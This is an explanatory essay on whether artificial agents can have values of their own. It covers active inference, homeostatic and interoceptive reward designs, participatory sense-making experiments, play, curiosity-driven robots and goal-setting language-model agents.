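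An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible external cause of what it senses. It can, at least in principle, calculate free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprise low. The organism can do this by changing its internal model to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits the model, as someone who is getting cold does by putting on a coat.

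An agent chooses between courses of action by estimating the free energy it can expect from each. The estimate is lower for actions expected to lead to states the agent prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. In these models, preferring a state means expecting to be in it, so an agent that strongly expects to be warm will act to become warm.

Kiverstein and colleagues propose that this could give an artificial agent a norm of its own. They want to build on self-sustaining habits, since engineers have found it hard to make machines that physically produce themselves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

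1. Reducing free energy is not enough for agency. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam come to swing in time, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion.
2. Living things do something the pendulums can't do. They select actions according to the free energy they expect in the future.
3. An agent that does this has a continuous indication of how it is faring. If its free energy is rising it may be in danger, and if it is falling things are going well.
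4. The agent can use this indication to regulate its dealings with its surroundings, so the demand to minimise expected free energy could serve as an intrinsic norm.

Their main example is a running and tumbling bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues simulated in 2020. At first, tumbling is valuable to the bacterium because it learns what tumbling does. As it has less to learn, the value of tumbling falls, and the bacterium switches to running when it expects running to take it towards food. It manages at least some chemotaxis this way.

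The last step of the argument is the weak one. The simulated bacterium heads for food because it prefers a rising concentration of food, and the formula would work equally well with the opposite preference. A bacterium that expected to starve would have low free energy while starving. Kiverstein and colleagues also acknowledge that most models give the agent a ready-made list of actions to choose from. They suggest that an agent with a history of habits would not need such a list, because its habits would already make only some actions relevant.

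Enactive researchers, Di Paolo among them, object that organisms do not keep returning to one set of states. A caterpillar changes which states are normal for it when it becomes a butterfly, and a person does so to a lesser degree when learning a skill. A system that always settles back into the same steady pattern loses all trace of its history, but what an organism does now depends on the changes it has been through. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that to balance using what it knows against exploring, an agent must move between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any. They argue that such an agent would keep traces of its past. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had built a formal model of this kind.

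A second objection is mathematical. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined a class of simple systems and found that the equations apply only if the agent and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. Agency requires asymmetry, as when a bacterium regulates its exchanges with the sugar around it but the sugar does not. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can temporarily break their assumptions yet conform to them on average.

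That answer defends active inference as a description of organisms, but not the claim about norms. If an organism only approximately behaves as though it were minimising expected free energy, the formula can't be what makes things good or bad for it. Something else about the organism must do that, and the formula roughly describes the result.

Like Jonas, the philosopher Kathryn Nave locates that something else in metabolism. Friston's followers usually represent an organism's border as a Markov blanket, a set of sensory and active states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Kiverstein and colleagues report her view that a modeller can draw this border only after working out what holds the organism together, so the formula presupposes what needs explaining. Her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, extends the criticism to the principle's central claim, that a living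 system survives by keeping to its most likely pattern of activity.

Kiverstein and colleagues concede that a model of autonomy may lack autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The simulated bacterium has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with anything. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi add that meaning can make no difference to behaviour in a deterministic simulation, and conclude that an artificial agent needs some indeterminacy. But a programmer can easily add random numbers to the simulation, and it is hard to see how they would make food matter to the bacterium.

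### Two architectures from 2026

Recent designs combine several of these formulas. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) models AI systems on interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal condition, and proposes three modules. The homeostatic module applies a penalty when variables such as temperature or motor strain leave their preferred ranges. The allostatic module predicts when this will happen and makes the agent more cautious beforehand, as an artificial "gut feeling". The enactive module encourages the agent to explore, especially where it can learn how its own internal variables behave. A further layer balances the three modules and gives exploration more influence when the agent is safe.

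In the homeostatic module, the agent's reward is

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

where λ sets how much the agent's condition counts against its work. Suppose that delivering a parcel earns a robot 10, and that the internal cost of overheating on the way is 4. With λ at 1, the delivery is worth 6 and the robot sets off. With λ at 3, it is worth −2 and the robot waits.

Candia-Rivera suggests that a reward of this form may prevent success at a task from compensating for internal breakdown. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because if the parcel is worth 100, the robot will overheat at either setting. The layer that weighs the modules has to prevent this compensation by treating the most basic limits as constraints that no reward can override. The designer has to choose those limits, along with λ, the preferred ranges and the signs of future trouble that the allostatic module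 monitors.

Candia-Rivera proposes to test the framework by removing one or two modules at a time, and predicts that all three together will achieve more than the sum of their separate contributions. Candia-Rivera treats meaning as "engineered forms of relevance", does not claim that such a machine would care about anything, and leaves the philosophical dispute open.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, claim much more for their agent, which must meet three competing needs in a simple virtual world. They argue that needs are not interchangeable, so being eight-tenths of the way to overheating is different from being eight-tenths of the way to suffocation. If an organism in a burning building added these up as sixteen-twentieths of "total need", it could lower the total by avoiding the flames, but would then suffocate.

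The drive formula can misjudge which of two agents is worse off. An agent with 10 units of energy and no water has a drive of 10. An agent with 2.5 units of each has a drive of 10.6, so the formula ranks it as worse off, even though the first agent has nothing to drink. Raising both exponents from 2 to 4 corrects the ranking by giving more weight to extreme shortages. The first agent's drive stays at 10 and the second's falls to 8.9. But nothing in the formula favors 4 over 2, and the designer has to know already that running out of water is fatal.

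The agent that Solms and colleagues describe represents each need separately. It decides which one to attend to based on how urgent each is and what its surroundings allow, much as a lecturer may notice a full bladder only when the lecture ends. But they acknowledge that it still chooses a course of action by comparing a single number, the expected free energy. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues had instead given each need its own learner and let the learners compete over what to do. According to Yoshida and colleagues, this seemed to make the agent more efficient in complex surroundings.

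Solms and colleagues contrast their agent with language models, whose false answers have no consequences for their survival. When the agent misjudges its needs, they write, it "moves toward its own oblivion". The agent can misjudge its needs because it has no direct access to its simulated body. Separate programs track the body and the surroundings, send the agent partial observations, and receive its actions.

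Solms and colleagues predict that one could therefore deceive their agent with signals that had reliably accompanied relief from a need. The agent would keep returning to a place with those signals after the relief had stopped. Zebrafish similarly return to places where experimenters have given them drugs with no nutritional value, and many researchers take this behaviour in animals as evidence of feeling. Solms and colleagues think their agent might also feel something, but they concede that behaving this way would not show it, and they base their case on its internal mechanism.

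Whether or not this agent feels anything, it is closer to a living thing than the simplest reward formulas are, because it can be wrong about what it needs, just as the bacterium that swims towards saccharin is wrong about what will feed it. However, the agent's actual need is another number in the simulation. The programmers also specified the states it prefers. Solms and colleagues defend this by pointing out that evolution programmed human preferences too.

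The agent's oblivion is harder to take literally. Solms and colleagues say that the program runs the same way every time someone starts it, so an agent that has "died" can repeat the same life from the beginning. They cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness but allows that robots with real requirements for energy and structure could have a real, non-biological homeostasis. Their agent has no such requirements. If its controller ran on the battery it was regulating, a wrong estimate could shut the controller down, although someone could still recharge the battery and restart it.

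## What does interaction with others add to an agent's values?

The formulas for internal reward describe an agent on its own, but people acquire many of their likes, duties and standards by dealing with one another. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an interaction can create meanings that none of the participants brought to it. One of their examples is a conversation over a video link with a short delay. The first speaker calls a presentation pretty good. She takes the pause caused by the delay as disagreement, so she adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. The second speaker, who may have liked the presentation just as much, now replies that someone has to do that kind of work. Their shared verdict ends up lukewarm, though neither meant to lower it.

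In what De Jaegher and Di Paolo call participatory sense-making, people coordinate what they do, including how they interpret things, and their evaluations change as a result. Experiments provide good evidence that an interaction can produce coordination that neither participant could produce alone, but the evidence that coordination can give anyone new values is much weaker.

### Kinds of coordination

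Di Paolo and colleagues use "coordination" to mean any non-accidental match between the behaviour of two or more agents, and they distinguish several kinds.

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | Something outside the agents triggers the behaviour | Two people in the street turn their heads because someone behind them screams |
| Pre-established | The agents already share a disposition | Two people turn their heads together because each has a neurological quirk that makes them do so every hour on the hour |
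| Interactional | The interaction itself produces the match | Two people who meet in a narrow corridor keep stepping to the same side |
| Functional | The match helps an interaction to begin or continue | Two wolves circle each other, head to tail |

Functional coordination is defined by its effect and the other kinds by their cause, so one event can be both interactional and functional. For example, one wolf walks past another that is sitting down, and the second gets up and sets off in the opposite direction. They then begin to circle each other instead of parting, and the circling keeps them together while they size each other up. De Jaegher and Di Paolo think that whether the wolves intend to fight is a result of the circling.

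When two people meet in a corridor and step to the same side, they are still face to face. They can do little except step back the other way, and they again do this together. The encounter sustains itself even though both people want it to end. It stops when they break the symmetry in some other way, for instance when one invites the other to go first.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define an interaction as social when the participants regulate their contact with each other so that it becomes self-sustaining, and remain autonomous while it lasts. People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, but they are not interacting socially because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. A dancer who let her partner carry her around like a doll would no longer be dancing with him, because she would have given up her autonomy.

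Coordination between two systems is no sign that anything matters to either of them. Pendulum clocks on the same wall fall into step because tiny vibrations pass between them. In a 1997 experiment, Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of people to swing pendulums without synchronising. The pairs managed this when they were not looking at each other, but tended strongly to fall into step when they were.

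### Robots that take turns

In *Behavioural coordination, structural congruence and entrainment in a simulation*, Di Paolo (2000) studied pairs of simulated robots that could interact only by sound. Each had a round body, two wheels, a loudspeaker and two microphones. Artificial evolution selected robots that found each other and stayed close together. A robot's microphones picked up its own sound along with its partner's, so a robot that called as loudly as it could would drown out its partner. But if both kept silent, neither could find the other.

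The successful pairs solved the problem as follows:

1. Each robot kept turning on the spot. Sound weakens as it passes through a robot's body, so the partner's call grew louder and softer at each microphone as the body turned in and out of the way. The robot's own call did not vary like this, because the loudspeaker turned with the microphones.
2. The rhythm of the partner's call affected the robot's own output, and it began to call rhythmically too.
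3. Each robot's rhythm altered the other's until they were calling alternately, so that each could hear the other.

Once they were close together, the robots also moved in a regular alternation that looked like a dance. The pattern sometimes broke down and then recovered.

Di Paolo then tested single robots with a recording of a partner from an earlier, successful interaction. The robots could not produce the turn-taking or the dance. The recorded calls did not adjust to what the robot was doing, and these robots could coordinate only with a partner that was also adjusting to them.

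De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe a similar test with babies, which Murray and Trevarthen published in 1985. Babies and their mothers interacted over a video link, and the babies became upset when a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier replaced the live picture. Both tests show that the interaction depends on a partner who responds. But the babies were distressed when their mothers stopped responding to them, while the robots only performed badly.

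Matt Quinn's 2001 simulation better illustrates how interaction can produce something that neither participant brought to it. Two identical robots had to travel together in a straight line, which required one to lead and the other to follow. Neither had a preset role, so they allocated the roles through a series of stereotyped movements, in which one robot in effect offered to lead. Afterwards, a movement that was right for the leader could be wrong for the follower. The roles came from the interaction, but they mattered only because Quinn had set the robots a task that required them.

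Later work extends the idea to groups. *Collective decision making by embodied neural agents* (Coucke, Cleeremans and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten agents choosing between two sources of a stimulus, which one can think of as food. Each agent had four oscillators, loosely modelled on brain rhythms. Two were connected to its sensors and two steered it. The agents started in the same place but faced different ways. They gave off the stimulus themselves, so they attracted one another. They gathered at one source when this attraction was strong enough and split up when it was weak.

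If an agent's internal connections were too strong, its oscillators locked together and it stopped turning in response to what it sensed. Coucke and colleagues conclude that a group decides well when the influences within agents, between agents and from the surroundings are balanced. Interaction in this model can change which source an agent goes to, but not what attracts it, because the equations fix that.

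### Two people on a line

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) reports the best-known human experiment on the subject. The experiment concerns perceptual crossing, the meeting of two people's perceptual activities, as when they catch each other's eye. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the experiment in detail.

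Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms. Each used a computer mouse to move along the same invisible line, which was 600 pixels long and joined at the ends. They felt a touch on one finger whenever they passed over an object, and there were three objects for each person to find, all 4 pixels wide:

- **The partner.** When the two people met, both felt the touch.
- **The fixed lure.** This stayed in one place, and only one of the two people could feel it.
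- **The attached lure.** This stayed 50 pixels from the partner and copied every movement the partner made. A person who passed over it felt a touch, but the partner felt nothing.

*Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching the partner to mutual eye contact, and touching the attached lure to looking at someone who is looking away. The ten pairs of participants knew that another object was moving besides their partner, but not how it moved. Their task was to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

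| | Partner | Attached lure | Fixed lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of all touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

People could tell a moving object from a fixed one, but they could not recognise their partner. The last row shows that a touch from the attached lure was at least as likely to lead to a click as a touch from the partner. People clicked on the partner more often, as the first row shows, because they met the partner more often.

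Participants met so often because someone exploring by touch tends to reverse after feeling an object and pass over it again. When two people touch each other, both reverse, so they keep meeting. If one of them touches the other's attached lure, the other feels nothing and eventually moves away, taking the lure along. The pair thus solves a problem that neither person can solve alone. Lenay and Stewart found that people clicked when they had felt many touches from something they could not pin down to one place. This is a sensible rule, but the attached lure also satisfies it if the partner stays near one spot.

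Di Paolo and colleagues repeated the task with simulated agents, which reversed direction whenever they touched anything. These agents had more trouble with the fixed lure than people did, and they distinguished it from a partner by how long each touch lasted. Suppose an agent 4 pixels wide moves at 1 pixel per step. To pass completely over a fixed object of the same width, it has to travel 8 pixels, which takes 8 steps. Passing a partner that is coming the other way at the same speed takes only 4 steps. The partner therefore feels half as big as the lure, although they are the same size.

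The difference in apparent size exists only while both agents keep moving in opposite directions, and it also keeps them together. The meaning of "small" clearly depends on the interaction, since it indicates a partner only because of what both agents are doing. This meaning is as fragile as the light-seeking robot's value signal, which tracked the light only because of how that robot moved. A smaller or larger fixed lure easily fooled the agents.

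### Is the interaction part of the recognition?

De Jaegher and Di Paolo take perceptual crossing experiments to show that people can make sense of something together without knowing how they do it. Critics think that individual mechanisms explain the result. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, who favour the enactive view, set out this objection in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (2016). According to the critics, each person only has to detect that something is moving and then click. People also clicked on the attached lure, when there was no two-way contact, so the critics conclude that such contact cannot be part of the judgement and only brings the right object within reach more often.

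Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, acknowledge that people who clicked at random times would have scored about the same. Random clicking would have produced similar results for the partner and the attached lure, but it would not explain why people so rarely clicked on the fixed lure, which they touched often.

One way to answer the critics is to show that individuals can learn to recognise the interaction. Lenay and Stewart replaced the touches with sounds, a different one for each object, and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to which object. The participants matched all three correctly in 60 of 80 sessions. But Froese and colleagues point out that someone could succeed just by noticing which of the two moving objects' sounds played more often.

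Froese and colleagues made the touches identical again and changed the instructions. They told 17 pairs of players to help each other as teams in a tournament, and allowed each player one click per one-minute trial. A team won a point for each correct click and lost one for each mistake, but did not learn its score until later. The median player was right 92% of the time. This time players distinguished their partner from the attached lure, clicking after 1.17% of contacts with the partner and 0.65% of contacts with the lure.

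Players also tended to succeed together. Both clicked correctly in 131 trials, while only one did so in 76. When both were right, their clicks were often close together, although neither could sense the other's click. The most common gap was under two seconds, in 20 of the 131 trials. Players who succeeded together had also taken turns more in the ten seconds beforehand, one moving while the other kept still, and they reported a clearer sense of their partner's presence (3.11 on average on a four-point scale, against 2.75 when only one player was right). *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020), a replication with 20 trials per pair, likewise links clear awareness to mutual recognition and not to one player's recognition of the other. In the 2014 study, however, one player who clicked 11 times and was always right reported no experience of the partner at all.

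A critic can still say that each player recognised the other separately. Deschamps and colleagues find this hard to believe, since it would make the timing of the clicks a coincidence. But separate recognition could also explain the timing, because two players who touch both feel it at the same moment, and a good spell of turn-taking gives both good evidence at once. The results show that players used something only a responsive partner could provide. Whether the interaction was part of their recognition or a cause of it depends on where one draws the boundaries of a mind, and more experiments of this kind are unlikely to settle that.

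### From coordination to value

Even if the enactive side is right about recognition, recognising a partner is different from acquiring a value. In all these experiments, the experimenters decided what counted as success before the interaction began. Di Paolo selected robots for staying close, Auvray and colleagues told people to find each other, and Froese and colleagues gave points. Interaction helped the participants reach a goal they already had. To find a new value, an experimenter would have to leave the goal open and test whether the participants would give up something else they wanted in order to continue what they had developed together.

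People's own accounts come closest to evidence of value. For *Dancing together in virtual space*, Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) collected written reports from 54 people after perceptual crossing trials. One participant described moments of moving in unison with the partner as "warm and safe". Another compared the contact to a blind dance, in which one leads and follows at the same time. These people evidently valued the contact, even though it consisted only of vibrations from a handle. But most people like company, so they probably already valued such contact before the trials.

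The enactive definition of value links interaction to value more directly, because it applies to any precarious process that sustains its own identity, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo say a social interaction is such a process while it lasts. When two people trying to pass in a corridor keep stepping to the same side, each matching step would then be good for the encounter, because it keeps the encounter going. But both people want to get past, and neither is worse off when they do, so the values of an interaction, if it has any, need not be values for anyone taking part.

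De Jaegher and Di Paolo's more usual cases concern the participants themselves. They imagine a game of charades in which a player has to convey the word "window". He draws a square in the air and mimes pulling something open, and his team guesses a box, a picture, a cupboard and a wardrobe. He then mimes pushing the window outwards and leaning through it, and they guess correctly. His gestures and their guesses have shaped each other, and the team now has a sign for "window" that it can use again when the film is *Room with a View*. But the sign is a new means to a goal the players had from the start, which was to guess the title.

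### Shared norms and language

Conventions are a stronger case because they can create new ways of going wrong. De Jaegher and Di Paolo imagine two French people who have lived in Britain for years and meet there for the first time. Their French habit is to kiss on the cheek when saying goodbye, but the British custom is not to, so they lean in tentatively and settle the matter as they go. If they become friends and always kiss when they part, one may later feel slighted when the other leaves without a kiss, though the same omission would have meant nothing at their first meeting.

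In *From participatory sense-making to language*, Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014) argue that language grows out of tensions like the one between the two French people. What an individual is trying to do may conflict with what would keep the interaction going. As people deal with such conflicts, they arrive at repeatable ways of acting, which become conventions. People who grow up among these conventions absorb them and use them to regulate their own conduct as well as their dealings with others. A speaker who uses the wrong word has then made a mistake by a shared standard, even if everyone understands and nobody is harmed.

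Some critics doubt that the enactive approach can explain language. They argue that a theory based on an organism's contact with its immediate surroundings cannot account for talk about what is absent or abstract. Cuffari and colleagues answer that this confuses contact with meaning. They hold that meaning lies in how an agent regulates its contact with the world, and that a human being's world is already full of words, rules and other people. This answer clears up a misunderstanding but does not show how conventions arose from simpler interactions.

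A standard can be new even if people had older reasons for adopting it. This seems to answer another objection from sceptics about new values, that the two friends already wanted to be on good terms and the kiss only gave them another way to show it. But someone can follow a standard without valuing it. A guest may observe every rule of etiquette at a dinner without caring about any of them. Similarly, language models follow the conventions of dozens of languages more reliably than most people do, but this does not show that grammatical mistakes matter to them.

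On De Jaegher and Di Paolo's account, interaction could not give a machine its first values, because they require every participant in a social interaction to be autonomous already. If one side has no autonomy, they write, the other is dealing with a tool, an object or a problem. A person's values might change in conversation with a machine that lacks autonomy, but the machine would have no values to change.

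## How can play create new values?

People can acquire standards together, as when two friends come to expect a kiss at parting, but they also invent standards alone. A child who has bounced a ball nine times in a row may be unhappy that she cannot reach ten, though nobody asked her to try. Di Paolo and colleagues use this example in their account of play, through which they think human beings become able to make new values for themselves. They call the account speculative, and unlike their work on value systems and social interaction, it includes no simulation.

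### Goals that nobody needs

The account starts from a puzzle raised by the developmental psychologist Margaret Donaldson. People constantly invent goals, as in sports, hobbies and record-breaking, and pursue them passionately. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that a theory of human intelligence should focus less on how people do mathematics and more on why they do it at all.

A marathon runner who finishes in three hours and one minute can be miserable about the extra minute, even though it makes no difference to her health and her friends may not notice it. Survival explains part of why people care about running, since running keeps them fit and winning may bring them money or admiration. It may also explain why people like to test themselves, but it doesn't explain why finishing in under three hours matters so much to this runner.

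Donaldson distinguishes four modes of mind by what a person is concerned with. In the point mode, which covers most animal activity, the concern is the here and now. The line mode extends that concern to the recent past, the possible future and other places. In the construct mode, people think about what happens at some time or place, whether or not they are involved, as when they generalise. In the transcendent mode, found in abstract thought and metaphysics, the concern has no time or place. Children acquire the modes in this order. Di Paolo and colleagues treat each new focus of concern as a new way of generating value, so they need to explain how anyone gets beyond the point mode.

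As with language, critics doubt that the enactive approach can do this. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that embodied theories would have to bring back internal representations to explain how someone pictures a childhood home. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that nobody has shown an enactive explanation to be impossible. They look for an activity that relies on bodily skill but leaves meanings open to change. Dance, music, ritual and play are better candidates than practical tasks, where the situation already determines what counts as success.

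### A blanket for a pillow

Animals play only when they have energy and time to spare and nothing urgent threatens them. In most species that play, mainly the young do so, but pet cats and dogs, which people feed and protect, keep playing as adults. An animal in this position is free to treat a situation as something it is not. A young baboon, for instance, may let a smaller infant chase it. Di Paolo and colleagues compare the baboon with the bacterium that swims towards saccharin. Both respond to something false, but only the baboon does so willingly.

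Running is fun for animals, and running away from another animal is more fun, as long as both signal that the chase is not real. Di Paolo and colleagues think make-believe begins in this kind of participatory sense-making. Human children take make-believe much further, and can pretend that a pen is a spaceship.

The psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that pretending starts with assimilation, which means dealing with a new thing using an existing pattern of action. For example, a 15-month-old child knows how to touch a pillow, lay her head on it and go to sleep. One day she does the same with a blanket, treating it as a make-believe pillow. She smiles because she enjoys using the pattern.

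Donaldson objected that assimilation alone would make the blanket and the pillow the same to the child, leaving her nothing to smile about. The child must notice that the blanket is not a pillow while she treats it as one, and part of the fun is a sense of getting away with something. Donaldson identified what Piaget left out, but a smile is weak evidence of what a 15-month-old has noticed, since the child might just like lying on blankets.

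Lev Vygotsky, another psychologist, argued that children begin to pretend because they want things they cannot have, such as a horse to ride, and play provides a substitute. To pretend, a child has to detach the meaning "horse" from horses and attach it to something within reach. At first the object has to resemble what it stands for, as a doll resembles a person. Later the child's own movements and noises supply most of the resemblance, so a spoon can stand for a car if she drives it along the table and makes engine noises. In time, children play for the sake of playing.

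That last step matters most for a theory of value, and it is the least explained. A substitute for riding still gets its value from the child's earlier wish to ride. Di Paolo and colleagues write that the value-generating properties of play "soon" become evident to the child, but they do not describe how she comes to want the substitute for its own sake.

### Making a rule and obeying it

Once the child has decided that the spoon is a car, she accepts the limits that come with it. A car cannot drive through the sugar bowl, so she steers around it. If she let the car do anything, the game would offer no challenge and would stop seeming real.

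A child bouncing a ball invents an arbitrary target of ten bounces, but she cannot reach it just by deciding that she has. Her body has to perform the bounces. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that the player both makes the law and follows it, so play is autonomous in the literal sense of setting its own laws. They add that the norm becomes "as serious as any biological norm". This is too strong in one way, because a child who gives up can start another game, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself dies. But the child may keep trying until her arms ache, so the norm can compete with her bodily needs for a while.

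A child bouncing a ball is free to change the rules of her game, but boredom gives her a reason not to change them whenever she fails. If the ball gets away after seven bounces, she can announce that seven was the target. But if she always moves the target to wherever she stops, it no longer constrains her, and the game soon becomes random and dull. A target she can reach every time is dull too. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, the best players keep making new rules that suit the state of the game, so that its possibilities do not run out. For example, a child who can easily manage twenty bounces might start clapping between them.

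Boredom ends a game much as death ends a cell's activity, and revising the rules to keep the game going resembles the way a cell adapts to stay alive. This makes play a plausible case of a process with norms of its own. However, a game's end depends on what the child finds boring, whereas chemistry determines when a cell dies. Unless someone explains boredom, the account has only derived new values from one the child already had, a liking for activities that are neither too easy nor too chaotic.

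The old liking does not fully explain the new value. Hunger explains why bread is good for a child, because bread nourishes her. But a liking for challenges explains only why she wants some target. Eleven bounces would satisfy that liking as well as ten, and ten matters to her because she chose it. If play creates values, it does so in the limited sense of giving a general appetite an object that nothing else had picked out.

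### Play as practice

Biologists often explain play by its later benefits. A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool is training movements it will need for hunting, so selection favoured kittens that played. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that such accounts may be right in particular cases, but object that they do not explain why animals are interested in playing, since the kitten has no plan to become a better hunter. They prefer the philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone's view that playing animals explore the feeling of what their bodies can and cannot do.

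The two explanations are compatible. If kittens that enjoyed pouncing practised more and later caught more mice, selection would have spread the enjoyment along with the habit, just as it presumably spread a taste for sweet food. Evolution can explain why animals want to play, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why a player cares about the tenth bounce, because no ancestor's survival depended on that.

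### A robot rewarded for learning

If the appetite for play is partly an appetite for learning, engineers can try to build it into robots. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) drew on psychologists who held that exploration is rewarding in itself, and most rewarding when a challenge is neither too easy nor too hard. Earlier researchers had rewarded robots for reaching situations they could not predict. Such a robot may keep running into a wall because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce off.

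Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded learning progress instead, meaning the rate at which the robot's predictions improve. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

1. The robot records what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. When it has collected enough of these records, it divides them into two groups so that the outcomes within each group are as similar as possible. It divides the groups again as they fill up, so each comes to cover a different kind of situation.
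3. Each group has its own predictor, and the robot keeps a list of that predictor's errors.
4. The robot calculates the progress in each group by subtracting the recent average error from the average error 15 predictions earlier.
5. It considers various actions and takes the one that belongs to the group with the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random, so that it can discover progress elsewhere.

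Suppose the robot has learned to tell three activities apart.

| Activity | Earlier average error | Recent average error | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into a wall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Turning its head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Biting a toy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The robot will bite the toy because its predictions about biting are still improving. It ignores the wall, where it is learning nothing, and its head, which it has already learned all it can about. When its predictions about biting stop improving, it will lose interest in biting too.

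In a simulation, a wheeled robot could control a toy by making high, middle or low sounds. One of these pitch ranges brought the toy straight to the robot, another made it stand still, and the third made it move at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. After about 250 random actions, it concentrated on bringing the toy to itself, which made the distance easy to predict. It then moved on to making the toy stand still, so that the distance depended on how it moved its own wheels. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. It learned the interesting part of the task about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

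Oudeyer and colleagues also put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, but started without any model of what these actions would do. In one run it first looked around, then bit in all directions, and then swung its leg in all directions. Later it began to bite the right toy, and finally to hit the other one. The researchers then ran 200 simulations based on the robot's recorded actions. In every simulation the robot came to bite the right toy regularly, and in 78% it came to hit the other toy regularly. The whole sequence, from looking around to aiming each action properly, occurred in 34%.

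Nobody rewarded the robot for biting or hitting, and its loss of interest in what it has mastered is a fair mechanical counterpart of boredom. But it cannot fail at biting, because it never sets itself the goal of biting, as a player might aim for a tenth bounce. The algorithm rewards better predictions, so the robot gets as much reward for learning to predict its misses as for learning to predict its bites.

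### Agents that choose and write their goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards for predicting better, like the robot dog's, from rewards for achieving goals that an agent has generated itself. They call an agent that generates and pursues its own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". They define a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. For the child with the ball, the representation might be the number 10, and the function would count bounces. In ordinary reinforcement learning with several goals, engineers supply both parts.

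Choosing what to practise is difficult when there are many goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, used learning progress to guide a small language model through a text-based world with 25,000 goals, from picking up an object to growing plants and animals. Four-fifths of the goals were impossible because something they required was missing. A second copy of the model learned to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal, and the agent usually chose goals whose estimates were changing fastest. Each goal's score was the size of that change, so if the agent's estimated chance of growing a plant had gone from 0.2 to 0.5, that goal scored 0.3. A goal it had always or never achieved scored 0. A goal it was forgetting scored above 0, so the agent would go back to it.

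Because a language model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice at one goal also updated the estimates for others. Gaven and colleagues' agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. The other methods did so only when an expert had grouped the goals for them, although an agent with that help learned faster than this one. The agent organises its own learning very well, but all its goals come from a list that somebody gave it.

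More recent systems write new goals. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) proposes skills as short Python programs, each of which calculates a reward. Other components turn the proposals into code and filter them, and a separate agent learns the skills from scratch. The foundation model also alters existing programs, so the system invents goals and revises the rules for achieving them. But the foundation model makes the rules and a separate agent has to follow them, whereas the child does both.

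Generating new games is not hard. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), researchers asked people to invent single-player games with scores, translated these into programs, and had a computer produce new games like them. Researchers have yet to find a machine that invents a game, plays it, and holds itself to the standards that result.

### Language models with nothing to do

Agents built on language models are the best candidates for creating new values through play, because one model can propose a goal, pursue it and judge the outcome. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks, but states that its goals always stay within the limits set by its construction or its instructions. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents without a task settled into one of three patterns: they built projects, investigated themselves or philosophised.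 The study attributes these patterns to the models' training data and architecture.

Some models choose goals in a rather unplayful way, repeating what they can already do instead of trying something new. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. People received nothing extra for learning the recipes, yet they tended to work through the potions and then rehearse them. They got 64% right in a surprise test at the end. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored in a way much closer to people's, so this is not a fixed limit of language models.

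The strongest evidence of machine play comes from Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?* They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, carry things and throw them, but had no assigned task. Every hour for 30 hours, the island reset and the agent started a new session but kept its notes.

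The agents invented many different goals. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop around it without touching the ground. Another arranged the cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand where the hour hand should be. They also revised their rules, adding new heights, timing rules and extra objects to a simple game of throw and catch until it became a kind of juggling. In 25 consecutive sessions, one agent drew a figure on the ground, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing one that wasn't on it.

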